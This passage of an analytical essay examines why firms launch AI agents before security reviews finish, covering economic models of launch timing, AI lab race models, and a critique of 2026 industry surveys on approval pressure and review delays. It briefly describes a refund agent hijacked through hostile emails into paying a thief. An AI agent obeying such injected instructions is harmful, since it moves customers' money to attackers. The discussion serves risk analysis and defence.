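Together these features tend to leave one firm dominant, so a company that launches a few weeks late can lose much more than those weeks' sales. Anderson also cites a result from network economics that the value of a customer base should equal the total cost of switching all the customers to a competitor. If 10,000 customers would each have to spend $500 to switch, they are worth $5 million to the firm that signs them first. A company that expects to lose those customers by waiting six weeks will not wait for a review that prevents $1.2 million of expected loss.

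This led to an approach that Anderson associates with Microsoft, which is to release a product on schedule and put it right a few versions later. He considers it perfectly rational in many such markets, and doesn't attribute it to stupid managers or Bill Gates's character.

A company building a platform also has to attract outside developers, and security makes their work harder. Windows NT had access controls, but Anderson points out that most applications ran with administrator rights or needed something just as dangerous. *Information Security Economics*, a later survey by Anderson and Moore, describes platform sellers that start with minimal protection and add more once they dominate the market, partly to lock customers in. A company that wants outsiders to write tools for its agent has a similar reason to grant broad permissions, since least privilege makes each tool harder to build.

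How far the first-mover argument applies to agents depends on the product. Connections to a customer's systems, stored memory and months of adjusted instructions all make an agent harder to replace. But many companies could change the underlying model without much trouble, and a retailer gains little when another adopts the same refund agent. The argument is strongest for platforms, and it probably doesn't apply when executives use it to hurry an internal agent for booking meeting rooms.

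### Buyers who cannot judge security

A careful seller could recover the cost of waiting if customers paid more for a well-reviewed agent, but customers can do that only if they can recognise one. Anderson illustrates the difficulty with the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market, in which 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones are worth $1,000 each. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they offer the average, $2,000. Nobody will sell a good car at that price. Buyers notice that only bad cars are on offer, and the price falls to $1,000.

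Anderson and Moore add that security can be worse than this, because sometimes even the seller doesn't know how secure its software is. Anderson's example of a large program with a million bugs helps to explain why. Each bug turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing, so an attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender who tests for ten million hours will find thousands, but probably not that one. Anderson puts the defender's chance of finding that bug within a year at 10%, but his figures give about 1%, which strengthens his point.

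Weeks of searching for flaws in a big system may therefore barely lower pT in the inequality. One solution Anderson considered was to make the security-critical part small enough to check thoroughly. This is the idea behind the reference monitor, which keeps the decision about each action outside the model. Anderson doubted that platform sellers would do this, because it would make developers' work harder.

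Another remedy is to have an outsider certify the product. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, however, the seller chooses and pays the evaluator. Anderson argues that this encourages sellers to look for whoever asks the fewest questions or takes the least time. He had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations and did not find the scheme satisfactory in any of them. The incentive is clear, although disputed cases are bound to look worse than the rest.

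A company that cuts its review short is unlikely to lose customers over it if they never find out, and outsiders still see little of what AI developers do before a release. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), finds that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers and deployers test and monitor for emerging risks. It also cites an argument that developers' incentives are poorly aligned with thorough risk assessment, and a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

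### Selling first and fixing later

A software company can also repair a product after selling it. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, built an economic model of this choice. Writing a patch costs the same whether ten people or ten million install it, whereas a carmaker has to pay to repair each car. A software company with a large market can spread the cost of a patch over many customers, which gives it a reason to release earlier, with more bugs, and patch later. Better patching also lets it enter the market sooner.

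The version of *Sell First, Fix Later* published in 2006 concludes that, in its model, a software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. The likely reason is that customers benefit from having the software sooner, and the monopolist can't charge them for all of that benefit.

Competition brings the launch date forward. In the 2003 version, Arora and colleagues also modelled two competing firms, and found that the firm whose product customers value more releases it earlier than a monopolist would. That firm's product has more bugs at first, but the firm spends more on patching. Customers may be better off as a result, so a buggy release doesn't by itself prove that the market has failed.

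These results depend on some simplifications. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, explain that Arora and colleagues make total sales depend on the release date and the amount of patching, and assume that bugs come to light at a predictable rate. In their model, how the number of users grows over time doesn't affect the release date. These assumptions fit crashes and wrong totals better than attacks, because an attacker may exploit a new flaw against every customer at once.

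August and Niculescu assume that the number of users grows over time, which affects when a company should release in two ways. First, a flaw damages goodwill less if it surfaces early, while few people have the product. Second, users find bugs. Microsoft's chief executive said in 2002 that automatic error reports had helped the company address, in one update, 29% of the errors involving Windows XP and the programs running on it. Early release therefore gives a company a lot of free testing, though August and Niculescu show that in some cases a company should release later when its users report more bugs.

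An agent's users will not report all of its failures. A crash is obvious, but a refund that a hijacked agent sends to a thief looks like any other refund, and the customer whose name is on the account may never hear of it. The retailer would still learn a lot from a small launch about clumsy replies and misread complaints, but much less about attacks unless somebody deliberately tried some.

Patching also doesn't reverse what an agent has already done. A new version can stop the refund agent from obeying a certain kind of email, but it can't bring back the money or make leaked records secret again. The loss grows with every bad action before the patch. Suppose the payment system allows at most 400 automatic refunds a day, of up to £50 each. An attacker could take £20,000 a day, or £200,000 if nobody noticed for ten days. The retailer is closer to the carmaker in this respect, because each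 bad action needs its own remedy, if there is one.

If an agent only drafts replies, a company still has good reason to launch it before the review is finished and fix flaws later, since a clerk can discard a bad draft. The same reasoning is fair for an agent that issues refunds, if its limits hold and somebody checks the accounts each day. It is poor for an agent that can email the whole customer database, because all the damage could be done before anyone starts on a patch.

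A company that runs the agent on its own servers can also repair the product for everyone at once, or switch off a dangerous tool within minutes. *Patching the Cloud*, which extends the earlier models to software that the seller runs, finds that such a seller should release earlier, with more defects, and fix a smaller proportion of them, even though it bears more of the cost of defects than a company whose customers run the software themselves. Raising s therefore doesn't guarantee a later launch if the same change also makes an early launch more profitable.

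### Several firms that depend on one model

Many companies that deploy agents rent the model from a provider, so the amount of safety work depends on both companies. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses a market in which one provider serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its model as a chatbot. The provider first decides how much safety training to pay for, then bargains with each firm over a fee. Each firm then decides how much training to add, and finally how much to sell. In the basic version of the analysis, if the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, only the firm pays for the damage.

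A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b/n^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, n is the effective amount of safety data, b is how heavily a lack of data is punished, and β is how quickly more data help. The first batches of data prevent many accidents and later ones prevent fewer. A firm keeps adding data until the next batch costs more than it saves. If β is 1, doubling the penalty b makes the firm want about 41% more data in total.

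Tsoy finds that competition generally makes the firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so much of the profit it gains is profit they lose.

This is good news for customers up to a point. The industry's most profitable amount of safety is a low standard, however, and Tsoy's broader measure, which adds the benefit consumers get from the products, still leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to them. The firms' spending passes even that broader standard only if

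γ²(m − 1) + γ > 2

where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. Two firms can never meet this condition. Three can if their products are close substitutes (γ = 0.8), while firms with rather different products (γ = 0.5) would have to number at least eight. Fiercer competition can also reduce the total spent on safety, because it eats into the profits that a safer model would protect.

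The provider has a different problem. It may spend too little on safety because its work improves the model for every firm, but its fees recover only part of the benefit. The firms might pay for more safety work if they could bargain together, but each bargains alone. The retailer whose supplier never tested its agent against hostile emails is in a similar position. Every customer of that supplier would benefit from those tests, but no single customer has much reason to pay for all of them. In Tsoy's model, the provider spends more on safety when it charges a subscription than when it charges by use.

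Tsoy's model covers lower-impact errors that more training data can reduce, and it assumes that adopting the AI model won't drive any firm out of business. It fits prompt injection poorly, because more training hasn't removed that weakness. Tsoy's model also leaves out when firms launch. It gives a reason to expect that competition makes firms spend more on safety, but a firm could spend generously and still launch before its tests are finished.

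### Races between AI developers

Race models do include time. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) considers three laboratories that each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable. Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize. Speed also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three businesses, but each laboratory counts only a third of the risk it adds. That third plays the same role as s in the inequality.

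Gan calculates how much another month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks, before a laboratory accepts it. Under a common rule for all three laboratories, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough, which just offsets receiving profits later. A racing laboratory requires 8.3 points. Ignoring the risk to the others accounts for 0.5 points of this, and the contest for the prize accounts for 7.5. The race takes 18 months, compared with 69 under the common rule. These figures describe a scenario, in which Gan chose the speed of the race first and fitted the strength of the contest to it. They still show how a prize for arriving first can add more pressure to launch than ignoring the risk to others does.

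Two other results from Gan's model are relevant to ordinary product launches. One laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them. Making every laboratory spend 25% of its computing on safety instead of 5% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, but the laboratories lose part of the safety gain by racing faster. A product team might similarly respond to a faster security review by launching earlier.

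A shared danger can also keep firms from racing. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose profits both end if a disaster occurs. The danger arises when the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. In the model, both firms race if the risk is low and hold back without a government telling them to if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because one can build a lead before the other responds.

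If one seller's refund agent leaks data, its rivals stay in business and may gain customers. Sellers of ordinary agents therefore have little of the shared fear that might slow the largest AI laboratories, but they still compete to be first.

### Bonuses for launching and blame for breaches

The inequality uses the company's gains and losses, but those of the person deciding whether to launch can be different. Suppose the head of customer service will receive a $40,000 bonus if the agent launches this quarter. If there were an incident, they think there is a 50% chance they would be blamed and lose $200,000 in pay. Skipping the review adds six percentage points to the risk of an incident, so it raises their expected loss by 0.06 × 0.5 × $200,000 = $6,000. They will want to launch, even if the company would bear the full $20 million cost of an incident and be $300,000 better off waiting.

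The CISO has the opposite problem. If they get no bonus for the launch and may lose their job over a breach, almost any reduction in risk is worth a delay to them. They might ask for a seventh week that lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. That week would prevent $20,000 of expected loss but cost the company $150,000. A company that lets the CISO decide alone can therefore wait too long. These incentives can lead to bad decisions even when neither person is reckless or timid.

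Bonus schemes vary, and some managers would delay a launch at their own expense. But timing widens the gap between the manager's interests and the company's. The bonus arrives within months, while a breach may come two years later, when the manager who pressed for the launch has another job and the CISO who inherited the agent is easier to hold responsible. Paying the bonus only after a year without a serious incident would bring their interests closer together.

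Blame doesn't reliably produce good security either. Anderson observes that managers often buy products they know to be mediocre or even defective from famous suppliers, because this makes them less likely to be fired when something goes wrong. He also thought that giving employees shares had not been enough to make security managers prudent, and wondered whether these managers knew too little about the threats. Similarly, a CISO who can't block a launch can put a long list of objections on file, which protects them after a breach but leaves the agent's permissions unchanged.

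### When reputation and demanding buyers are enough

Many executives would object that a careless company loses its customers, and sometimes it does. In the first example, a company that bears half of the $20 million loss shouldn't wait. But if a breach would also lose it more than $5 million in future business, its own loss exceeds $15 million, and six percentage points of that is more than the $900,000 cost of waiting.

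Buyers who insist on a finished review can change the decision even if no breach ever happens. If a bank refuses to use an agent until the seller finishes the review, the seller gains nothing from that bank by launching early, so the weekly cost of waiting, c, is lower. The company that bears half the loss does better by waiting once c drops below $100,000, which would happen if slightly more than a third of the $150,000 came from such buyers.

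There is evidence that customers can discipline software companies in this way. *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* examines how quickly sellers repaired known weaknesses. Competition from sellers of similar products brought a patch forward by 52 days on average, and the threat that somebody would publish the weakness brought it forward by about 24 days. Companies with larger sales were also faster. But these sellers had already released the flawed products, so customers could compare how long each took to respond. Comparing how carefully each tested before launch is much harder.

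Reputation therefore works best when buyers can tell a secure agent from an insecure one, trace an incident to the seller and switch to another. A large company that tests an agent itself before signing a contract can do all three. A small shop that rents a refund agent usually can't test it, and may not know whether the model, the agent or the shop's own settings caused a loss. The shop can leave in the first month, but after a year of connecting the agent to its stock, accounts and mail, it may decide that another breach would cost less than switching.

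## How much pressure do leaders report to approve AI agents?

Several surveys published in 2026 suggest that most leaders feel pressure to hurry the security review of AI agents. A manager whose bonus depends on a launch has a reason to hurry, as does a company that fears losing customers to a faster rival. Companies that sell security products sponsored many of these surveys, and the questions were often vague. The results are still good evidence that the pressure is common, but they can't reliably show exactly how common it is.

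### Approving AI despite security concerns

TrendAI's *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026), a press release of 25 March from Trend Micro's AI security business, gives the most direct figure: 67% of 3,700 business and IT decision-makers had felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns. One in seven called those concerns "extreme" but said they were overridden to keep pace with competitors and internal demand. Sapio Research, a market research firm, ran the survey in North America, Asia-Pacific, Europe, the Middle East and Africa, according to TrendAI's *Securing the AI-Powered Enterprise* (2026).

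TrendAI's release doesn't include the survey question. *Australian boards pressured to rush AI despite risks*, a news report by Lagonsin (2026), gives the closest wording. It reports that 66% of business decision-makers in Australia had felt pressure to approve AI initiatives "that posed potential security or compliance risks". Almost any AI project poses a potential risk, so a leader could truthfully say yes after a colleague repeatedly asked them to approve a translation tool.

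The survey covered AI in general, so a leader who approved a chatbot for drafting emails counts the same as one who gave an agent access to the payment system. The release doesn't give a time period, so one hurried meeting two years ago might count. The 67% would also include a leader who felt pressure but refused to approve the project. The figure therefore doesn't show how many companies cut a review short.

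The "extreme" figure is harder to interpret. It could mean one in seven of all respondents, about 530 people, or one in seven of those who felt pressure, about 350 people or just under 10% of the sample. It is also unclear who overrode the concerns. The American release doesn't specify whether a superior did, but in another version, TrendAI's *Organisations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026), the respondents were "overriding" the concerns themselves. The difference matters because a leader who was overruled by the chief executive did not choose to take the risk.

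Results vary somewhat by country. Lagonsin reports that nearly one in five Australian respondents called the concerns extreme. In the Philippines, 67% of IT leaders and 72% of business leaders had felt pressure, according to Daily Tribune's *Firms rush AI rollout despite security risks* (2026). That gap may not reflect a real difference between the two groups, because the Philippine sample had only 200 people. If they were split evenly, chance alone could easily produce a gap of five points.

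The 67% figure is the same in the American release and in IT Brief's *TrendAI flags agentic AI risks in enterprise deployment* (2026), but some of the survey's other figures differ. In the release, 64% of respondents had only moderate confidence in their understanding of the law on AI, and 48% thought agents would significantly improve cyber defence in the short term. IT Brief's article gives 55% and 44%. TrendAI may have corrected its numbers or quoted different groups of respondents.

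The finding also changed when others reported it. TechRadar's *These are the biggest risks businesses see around using AI* says that the pressure was to deploy generative AI and that the one in seven with extreme concerns "still approved deployment". TrendAI's American release supports neither detail.

### Agents that arrive faster than security teams can check them

Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) is about agents specifically. Economist Enterprise, the part of The Economist Group that sells services to businesses and governments, surveyed 804 business decision-makers between December 2025 and January 2026. All were vice-presidents or more senior, at companies that had agents in operation and at least $500 million in annual revenue. They were surveyed in Australia, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Spain, the UK and the US. Rubrik,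 which sells data protection and tools for monitoring agents, supported the study.

Ninety per cent of these executives said they were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate or govern them. This is awkward for business leaders to admit, so it is more persuasive than the same complaint from a security team that wants more staff.

But "evaluate or govern" combines two problems. Executives could agree with the statement if their company launches agents without any review, or if it reviews every agent thoroughly before launch but has too few people to monitor them all afterwards. The release doesn't quote the exact question or separate these cases.

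The release also attributes the 90% to competitive pressure but gives no figure for how many executives blamed competitors. A company can adopt agents faster than its security team can handle for other reasons, for example because agents have become cheap to build and every department wants one.

The choice of respondents probably also raises the figure. The survey covered only large companies that already had agents in operation, so it left out any that were still reviewing their first one in December 2025. It is also about a year old, and agents can now do considerably more.

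According to the same release, 98% of the 804 respondents said their organisations had already experienced a disruptive incident related to an agent. Nine in ten expected more incidents whatever safeguards they put in place. The release doesn't define "disruptive", so the term could cover anything from a deleted customer database to a double-booked meeting room. It lists fines, supply chain disruption, lost revenue and damaged reputation as the areas leaders considered most vulnerable, but it doesn't report how many companies had suffered any of them.

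### Where the pressure comes from

Fear of competitors appears in most of the surveys that touch on causes. Vanson Bourne, another market research firm, surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers across seven sectors, at companies with more than $500 million in revenue. In results published in November 2026, 87% said that AI initiatives need faster authorisation to stay competitive (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). The survey is part of a report by the technology consultancy Avanade and covers 11 markets, with 1,400 of the respondents in Asia-Pacific (Gadgets Magazine, 2026, *79 PERCENT OF APAC FIRMS SAY AI SPENDING IS TOO INCREMENTAL*).

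Similarly, *Insight to Impact*, an earlier article in The Executive Magazine on Avanade's research, reports that 85% of decision-makers worried that moving too slowly could leave them behind. This worry may be sincere but unjustified, since most large companies don't sell the platforms for which being first matters most.

Staff also create pressure by using AI before anyone approves it. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 31% of respondents reported unapproved tools in use, and 32% believed that people were using AI in ways their compliance team would not approve of. One mid-level manager at a Canadian healthcare company admitted to putting company information into an AI app despite understanding the security implications, arguing that "blocking access doesn't work". If a company delays approving an agent by six weeks, its employees may use unapproved tools in the meantime, which would make the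 delay risky too. Quickly approving a limited agent might reduce that risk.

Security chiefs also face pressure from having more to check with the same staff. The research firm Censuswide surveyed 1,600 CISOs around the world for Proofpoint, a security company. Eight in ten said they are expected to manage AI-related risks without a proportional increase in resources or expertise, Jones (2026) reported in September in *CISOs are feeling the security burden of accelerated AI use*. If the number of agents doubles and the review team doesn't grow, each review must either wait longer or cover less, even if nobody orders the team to cut corners.

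The evidence about boards is indirect. The security company Trellix surveyed 600 CISOs at companies with more than 1,000 employees about insider incidents, meaning harm caused by people or systems that a company trusts with access. Pogorelec (2026), in *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*, reports that 74% thought their board didn't clearly understand the risk, 92% said their accountability for such incidents had grown over the year, and 69% worried about personal liability. These answers fit the earlier suspicion that a CISO may be blamed for a launch that somebody else wanted. But they don't show that boards push for launches, and a board that misunderstands the risk could just as well be too cautious.

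None of these figures shows whether the pressure came from chief executives, boards or sales teams, and TrendAI's "internal demand" could mean any of the three. Knowing the source would be useful because a company can change its own bonus scheme or hire more reviewers, but it can't make its competitors slow down.

### Who pays for the surveys

TrendAI sells security for AI systems, and after its results it gives advice on governance, visibility and control. Economist Enterprise recommends that companies track what their agents do, recover quickly from failures, and test their recovery plans. Rubrik sells a product that monitors agents and undoes their mistakes.

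Rubrik, the survey's sponsor, sells products for recovering from agents' mistakes, so it has a commercial interest in whether companies review agents before launch. Its release describes disruption as a reality to manage and no longer as something to prevent. Rubrik criticizes companies for spending 55% of their cybersecurity budgets on prevention and 45% on response and recovery, but offers no evidence that a different split would reduce their losses. Companies do need to recover from mistakes, and only 30% of those surveyed had robust, fully tested ways to reverse an agent's actions. But a company that took Rubrik's argument literally might move money from examining agents before launch to cleaning up after them.

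A sponsor can influence a survey's result without falsifying anything. It can choose which questions to ask, word them to suit its case, and put the most alarming answer in the headline. It can also back several surveys that seem to confirm one another. Rubrik published a separate survey of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders, in which 86% expected agents to outpace their organisation's security guardrails. This is not independent support for the 90% in the Economist Enterprise study, because Rubrik backed both.

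Avanade has a different commercial interest, because it wants clients to attempt bigger AI projects. *Avanade urges firms to use AI to remake business models* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a campaign the consultancy began in October for companies to redesign their operating models, products and services around AI. One of the campaign's first published findings was that 73% of business leaders thought too much AI investment goes into incremental gains. Yet 45% of respondents to Avanade's survey put strong governance, access controls and responsible use among their highest priorities, and only 26% put deploying AI as quickly as possible there. That result is somewhat easier to believe because Avanade has little reason to advertise clients' caution, although a consultancy can sell governance work too.

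### Who answers them

News reports rarely mention a margin of error for these surveys, but anyone can calculate the usual one. For a random sample, the 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of people who gave an answer and n is the number of respondents. The margin is widest when p is 50%. With 250 respondents it is then 1.96 × √(0.25 / 250), or about ±6 percentage points. With 804 it is about ±3.5 points, and for the 90% answer in the Economist Enterprise study it is only about ±2. TrendAI's 67% has a margin of about ±1.5 points.

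Results for smaller groups within a survey have much wider margins of error. Economist Enterprise questioned 804 people in nine countries, an average of about 89 per country. A result of 50% from that many respondents would have a margin of about ±10 points.

These margins of error cover only the chance variation in a random sample, and surveys of executives rarely use one. Research firms usually recruit from panels of people who have signed up to answer questions, often for a reward. Busy executives may ignore the invitation, and those who answer may care more about the subject than those who don't. Some people also exaggerate their job titles to qualify.

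The effect can be large. If half of all leaders feel pressure to approve AI, and they are twice as likely as the others to complete a survey about AI risk, then 200 of them will answer for every 100 leaders without the pressure, and about 67% of respondents will report it. TrendAI's figure was also 67%. This doesn't show that its survey was biased in this way, but the result is compatible with a true figure of 50%. Surveying ten times as many people would shrink the calculated margin of error without reducing the bias.

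The overall figure also depends on the mix of companies surveyed. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 87% of respondents said their organisation needs a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. The share was 90% among companies with revenue between $500 million and $5 billion and 70% among larger ones, which implies that about 85% of respondents came from the smaller group. If Vanson Bourne had recruited equal numbers from each group, and the share within each had stayed the same, the overall figure would have been 80%.

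### What the words mean

The surveys also define incidents differently. Trellix found that 95% of companies had an insider incident linked to an agent or other autonomous system in the previous 12 months. Pogorelec points out that this figure doesn't show how many of the incidents were serious. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports another survey, of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, in which three in four organisations had, over the previous 12 months, run into a security problem involving AI or seen a warning sign.

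In one survey, 75% reported a "warning sign", while in the other, 98% reported a "disruptive incident", even though warning signs should be more common. The surveys had different respondents, and the 98% may cover a longer period. Even so, it's doubtful that either number measures a well-defined event.

The term "agent" is just as loose. An IT manager might use it for a chatbot that looks up holiday allowances, while a software engineer might mean a program that writes and releases code. The Vanson Bourne survey asked about five categories of AI, including conversational AI and robotic process automation, which typically follows fixed steps to copy data between systems. The 87% who want faster authorisation want it for AI initiatives in general, and many of them may not have been thinking of anything like the retailer's refund agent.

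How much the wording matters is easiest to see with visibility, a topic that several of the surveys cover. Rubrik found that only 23% of its respondents claimed full visibility into their agents, and its report noted that even this might be too high, according to IT Brief. Others found much more:

| Source | What respondents claimed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zorz | Visibility into how AI systems access data and systems | 84% |
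| Zorz | Ability to see and audit every action an agent takes | 49% |
| Economist Enterprise | Full visibility into their agents | about 33% |
| IT Brief, on Rubrik's survey | Full visibility into the agents in their environments | 23% |

The first two rows come from the same 1,100 people, and the narrower question produced a result 35 points lower, a difference many times the sampling error. Wording could probably change the answers to a question about pressure by as much. Many more people would say yes to "Have you ever felt pressure to approve an AI project?" than to "Did a superior tell you this year to approve an agent before its security review was complete?"

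### Statements that invite agreement

Many survey items ask whether the respondent agrees with a statement. People tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable, especially when they are answering quickly or have no firm opinion. For example, Zorz reports that 62% agreed they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. That statement is easy to accept because few people would insist that all their safeguards were right from the start.

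The Vanson Bourne results suggest how this could inflate a figure. Faster authorisation and better approval and control were each wanted by 87% of respondents. Pogorelec reports that 91% of those who wanted faster authorisation also wanted better control, and concludes that people pushing to shorten the sign-off don't trust it. The published figures imply that only about 60% of the other 13% of respondents wanted better control.

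Pogorelec may be right, since a company whose approval process is both slow and careless has good reason to want it faster and better. But people who tend to agree with most statements would give the same answers. The question about priorities is less prone to this problem because respondents had to choose what matters most, and only 26% chose the fastest possible deployment. A leader can think approvals should be quicker without being willing to give up much security for it.

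Researchers could test for this by giving half the respondents the opposite statement, such as "our approval process is fast enough to keep us competitive". If a large majority agreed with each version, the 87% would mean very little. Researchers could also ask how many agents the company deployed in the past year before their security review was complete, counting only agents that can change data or spend money, and who asked for the early deployment. Executives might still understate the number, but they would all be counting the same thing.

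## Will security and business leaders accept a delay?

Security and business leaders often put up with delays to AI projects, but nobody seems to have measured how long or costly a delay they would willingly accept. Instead, surveys mostly measure whether security staff want a pause or whether a company has already had a delay.

The retailer's CISO, for example, may want to pause every AI project but never get the chance. The head of customer service may have been through a two-month delay that someone else imposed, and may never agree to another. If they were willing to wait, they would agree to move the refund agent's launch from 1 March to mid-April, and give up six weeks of savings, before anyone knew whether the tests would find a flaw.

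### Wanting a pause

In Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025*, 48% of the 450 security leaders, managers and practitioners surveyed in early 2025 favoured a "strategic pause" to strengthen defences against threats from generative AI. The other 52% said they could defend themselves effectively without one. The shares add up to 100%, so respondents apparently couldn't answer that they were unsure or that it depended on the product. Cobalt sells penetration tests, in which experts attack a customer's system to find its weaknesses.

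These threats include criminals who use AI to write better phishing emails. A company can't stop them by delaying its own refund agent, so some respondents may have wanted a pause because of attackers' AI, not their employer's. The published result also doesn't specify how long the pause would last or what it would cost, so it doesn't show how many respondents would accept a long or expensive one.

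Half of the security leaders wanted a pause, compared with 45% of practitioners. These figures imply that roughly 270 leaders and 180 practitioners answered. With groups of that size, chance alone could produce a gap of nine points, so the five-point difference is poor evidence that leaders are more willing to wait.

Cobalt's own chief technology officer, Gunter Ollmann, thought a pause was unrealistic because businesses gain so much from the technology, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Half of Security Pros Want GenAI Deployment Pause*. He also argued that security teams can't wait because attackers aren't waiting. That is a good reason to keep working on defences but a weaker one to keep deploying agents, since nobody can hijack an agent that isn't running. Cobalt also makes money by testing products that companies intend to release, so it has more to gain from extra testing than from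 a general halt.

A pause would help only if companies used it to find and fix flaws. A third of Cobalt's respondents said their organisations didn't regularly test their generative AI products. In Cobalt's testing records for customers from 2022 to 2025, only 21% of the serious flaws in applications built on language models were fixed, the lowest rate for any kind of system it tests. Cobalt attributes this partly to pressure to launch and partly to flaws that only the model's supplier can fix. More time would help with the pressure to launch, but a company could wait months for its supplier and still have the flaw.

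### Delays that have already happened

The most detailed figures on past delays come from *The State of AI Friction* (Steffen, 2026), which the research firm Enterprise Management Associates prepared for Protegrity, a data protection company. The firm surveyed 152 IT and security leaders in April 2026, and 82.9% agreed that data security or compliance reviews had delayed AI projects on their way into production.

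The statement covers compliance as well as security, so privacy lawyers, rather than a threat model, might have caused a delay. About 55% of respondents named security reviews as a main bottleneck, and the paper's figures imply that about 47% named infrastructure costs and limits on computing power. If a project is waiting for both a review and more computing power, finishing the review sooner may not bring the launch forward.

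The 126 people who reported delays then estimated how long their projects had waited:

| Length of delay | Share of the 126 |
|---|---|
| Days | 4.8% |
| Weeks | 28.6% |
| 1–3 months | 37.3% |
| 4–6 months | 22.2% |
| 7–12 months | 4.8% |
| More than 12 months | 2.4% |

Two-thirds therefore reported a delay of at least a month, and nearly 30% reported four months or more. Those groups are about 55% and 24% of all 152 respondents.

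Lagonsin (2026), in *Enterprise AI deployments slowed by security reviews*, misstates the first result as "more than two-thirds of delayed projects". The survey counted people, each of whom gave one answer for all of their company's projects. A leader with one project stuck for five months and nine on schedule could give the same answer as a leader with ten stuck projects. Steffen makes a similar mistake by writing that AI projects face a 66.7% probability of a delay of a month or more. The probability for a single project could be far lower.

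Reduced-scope launches were about as common as delays. In the same survey, 42.8% said their company frequently deployed agents in a "diminished" state because of security concerns, and 38.8% said this happened occasionally, a total of 81.6%. The answer options may have raised this figure. Respondents could only say they rarely had to restrict an agent if they also agreed that their review process was "highly streamlined", and the only "no" option was for companies that hadn't yet tried to deploy agents with access to their systems.

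Calling an agent "diminished" also implies that the original plan was right. A refund agent that needs approval for refunds above £50 would count as diminished if the product team had wanted no limit, even if the limit was the most useful result of the review. Steffen treats such restrictions as capability that the company paid for and lost. That is fair when a reviewer removes a tool without time to examine it, but less fair when the reviewer has examined the tool and found that the agent didn't need it.

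Only two respondents (1.3%) said that risk or compliance concerns had paused their AI initiatives, while 88% planned to increase their budgets for agents by at least 10% over the next year. Companies evidently tolerate delays to particular projects without giving up on agents. But business leaders may have accepted those delays only because they had no way to overrule the reviewer.

### Surveys that mix delays with other outcomes

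Apono, which sells software for controlling access to company systems, reports an even higher figure. *New Apono Report Reveals 98% of Cybersecurity Leaders Are Slowing Agentic AI* (Avner, 2026) describes a December 2025 survey of 250 senior security professionals, in which 77% reported moderate slowdowns or added scrutiny and 21% reported significant delays or reduced scope. Apono's chief executive concluded that CISOs were "pressing the brakes".

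Added scrutiny doesn't always delay a launch, though. If the retailer's security team adds a two-day test to a schedule with a spare week, the agent still launches on time. A company that launched on time with fewer tools also counts the same in the 21% as one that waited six months. All 250 respondents agreed that attacks on agents' workflows would do more damage than traditional cyberattacks. Unanimity is unusual on a question about the future and suggests that the questions made it easy to say yes.

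MarTech Series' *81% of Enterprises Report AI Initiatives Delayed, Scaled Back, or Abandoned* reports a similar mixture from 228 senior IT and business leaders at large companies. The causes were gaps in data permissions and governance, which might mean a company couldn't tell whether its customers had agreed to a particular use of their data. The project would then have to wait even if the security team finished its threat model early.

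Aikido Security, which sells security testing, measured something different in *State of AI in Pentesting*, a survey of 200 security leaders and 200 engineering leaders at companies that run their software in the cloud. In the previous 12 months, 76% had stopped, restricted or rolled back "AI-driven behavior" because of security or safety concerns. ITPro's *Three quarters of firms have halted AI projects* changed "behavior" to "projects", which makes it sound as if many launches were cancelled. A team that blocked one command in a coding assistant could have answered yes, and so could a team that switched off an agent after months of use. Rollbacks usually happen after launch, so some of these cases may have resulted from a company's decision not to delay.

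The share was 98% among teams that release software several times a day and 49% among those that release monthly or less. Part of this gap exists because teams that release more often have more chances to need an intervention. If a team releases 12 times a year and each release has the same independent chance of leading to an intervention, a 49% chance of at least one in a year implies about 5.5% per release. At that rate, a team releasing weekly would have a 95% chance, but the survey's figure for weekly releases was 65%. The faster teams may therefore have had fewer interventions per release, even though a larger share of them had at least one.

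Aikido's report also groups companies that responded to slow testing by delaying releases with those that released on time and accepted known risks. It gives the combined total as 51% in its key findings and 64% in the main text, so neither number shows how many companies delayed.

### Do business leaders want to move faster than security leaders?

Information Security Media Group's *Second Annual Generative AI Study* surveyed more than 360 people in the third quarter of 2024, with business leaders and security professionals in separate groups. It is now old, and it covered generative AI in general, but it put the same questions to both groups:

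| Answer | Security | Business |
|---|---|---|
| AI is in production at our organisation | 34% | 16% |
| We have specific plans to buy AI within a year | 58% | 48% |
| Staff leaking sensitive data is a main concern | 81% | 71% |
| Inaccurate decisions are a main concern | 52% | 35% |
| We ban all use of generative AI | 11% | 16% |

Security leaders worried more than business leaders about most of the risks, but they were also more likely to report plans to buy AI and less likely to report a complete ban. (The study's figures don't support a statement in its text that security leaders reported bans twice as often.) These responses don't fit the idea of impatient executives held back by a reluctant security team.

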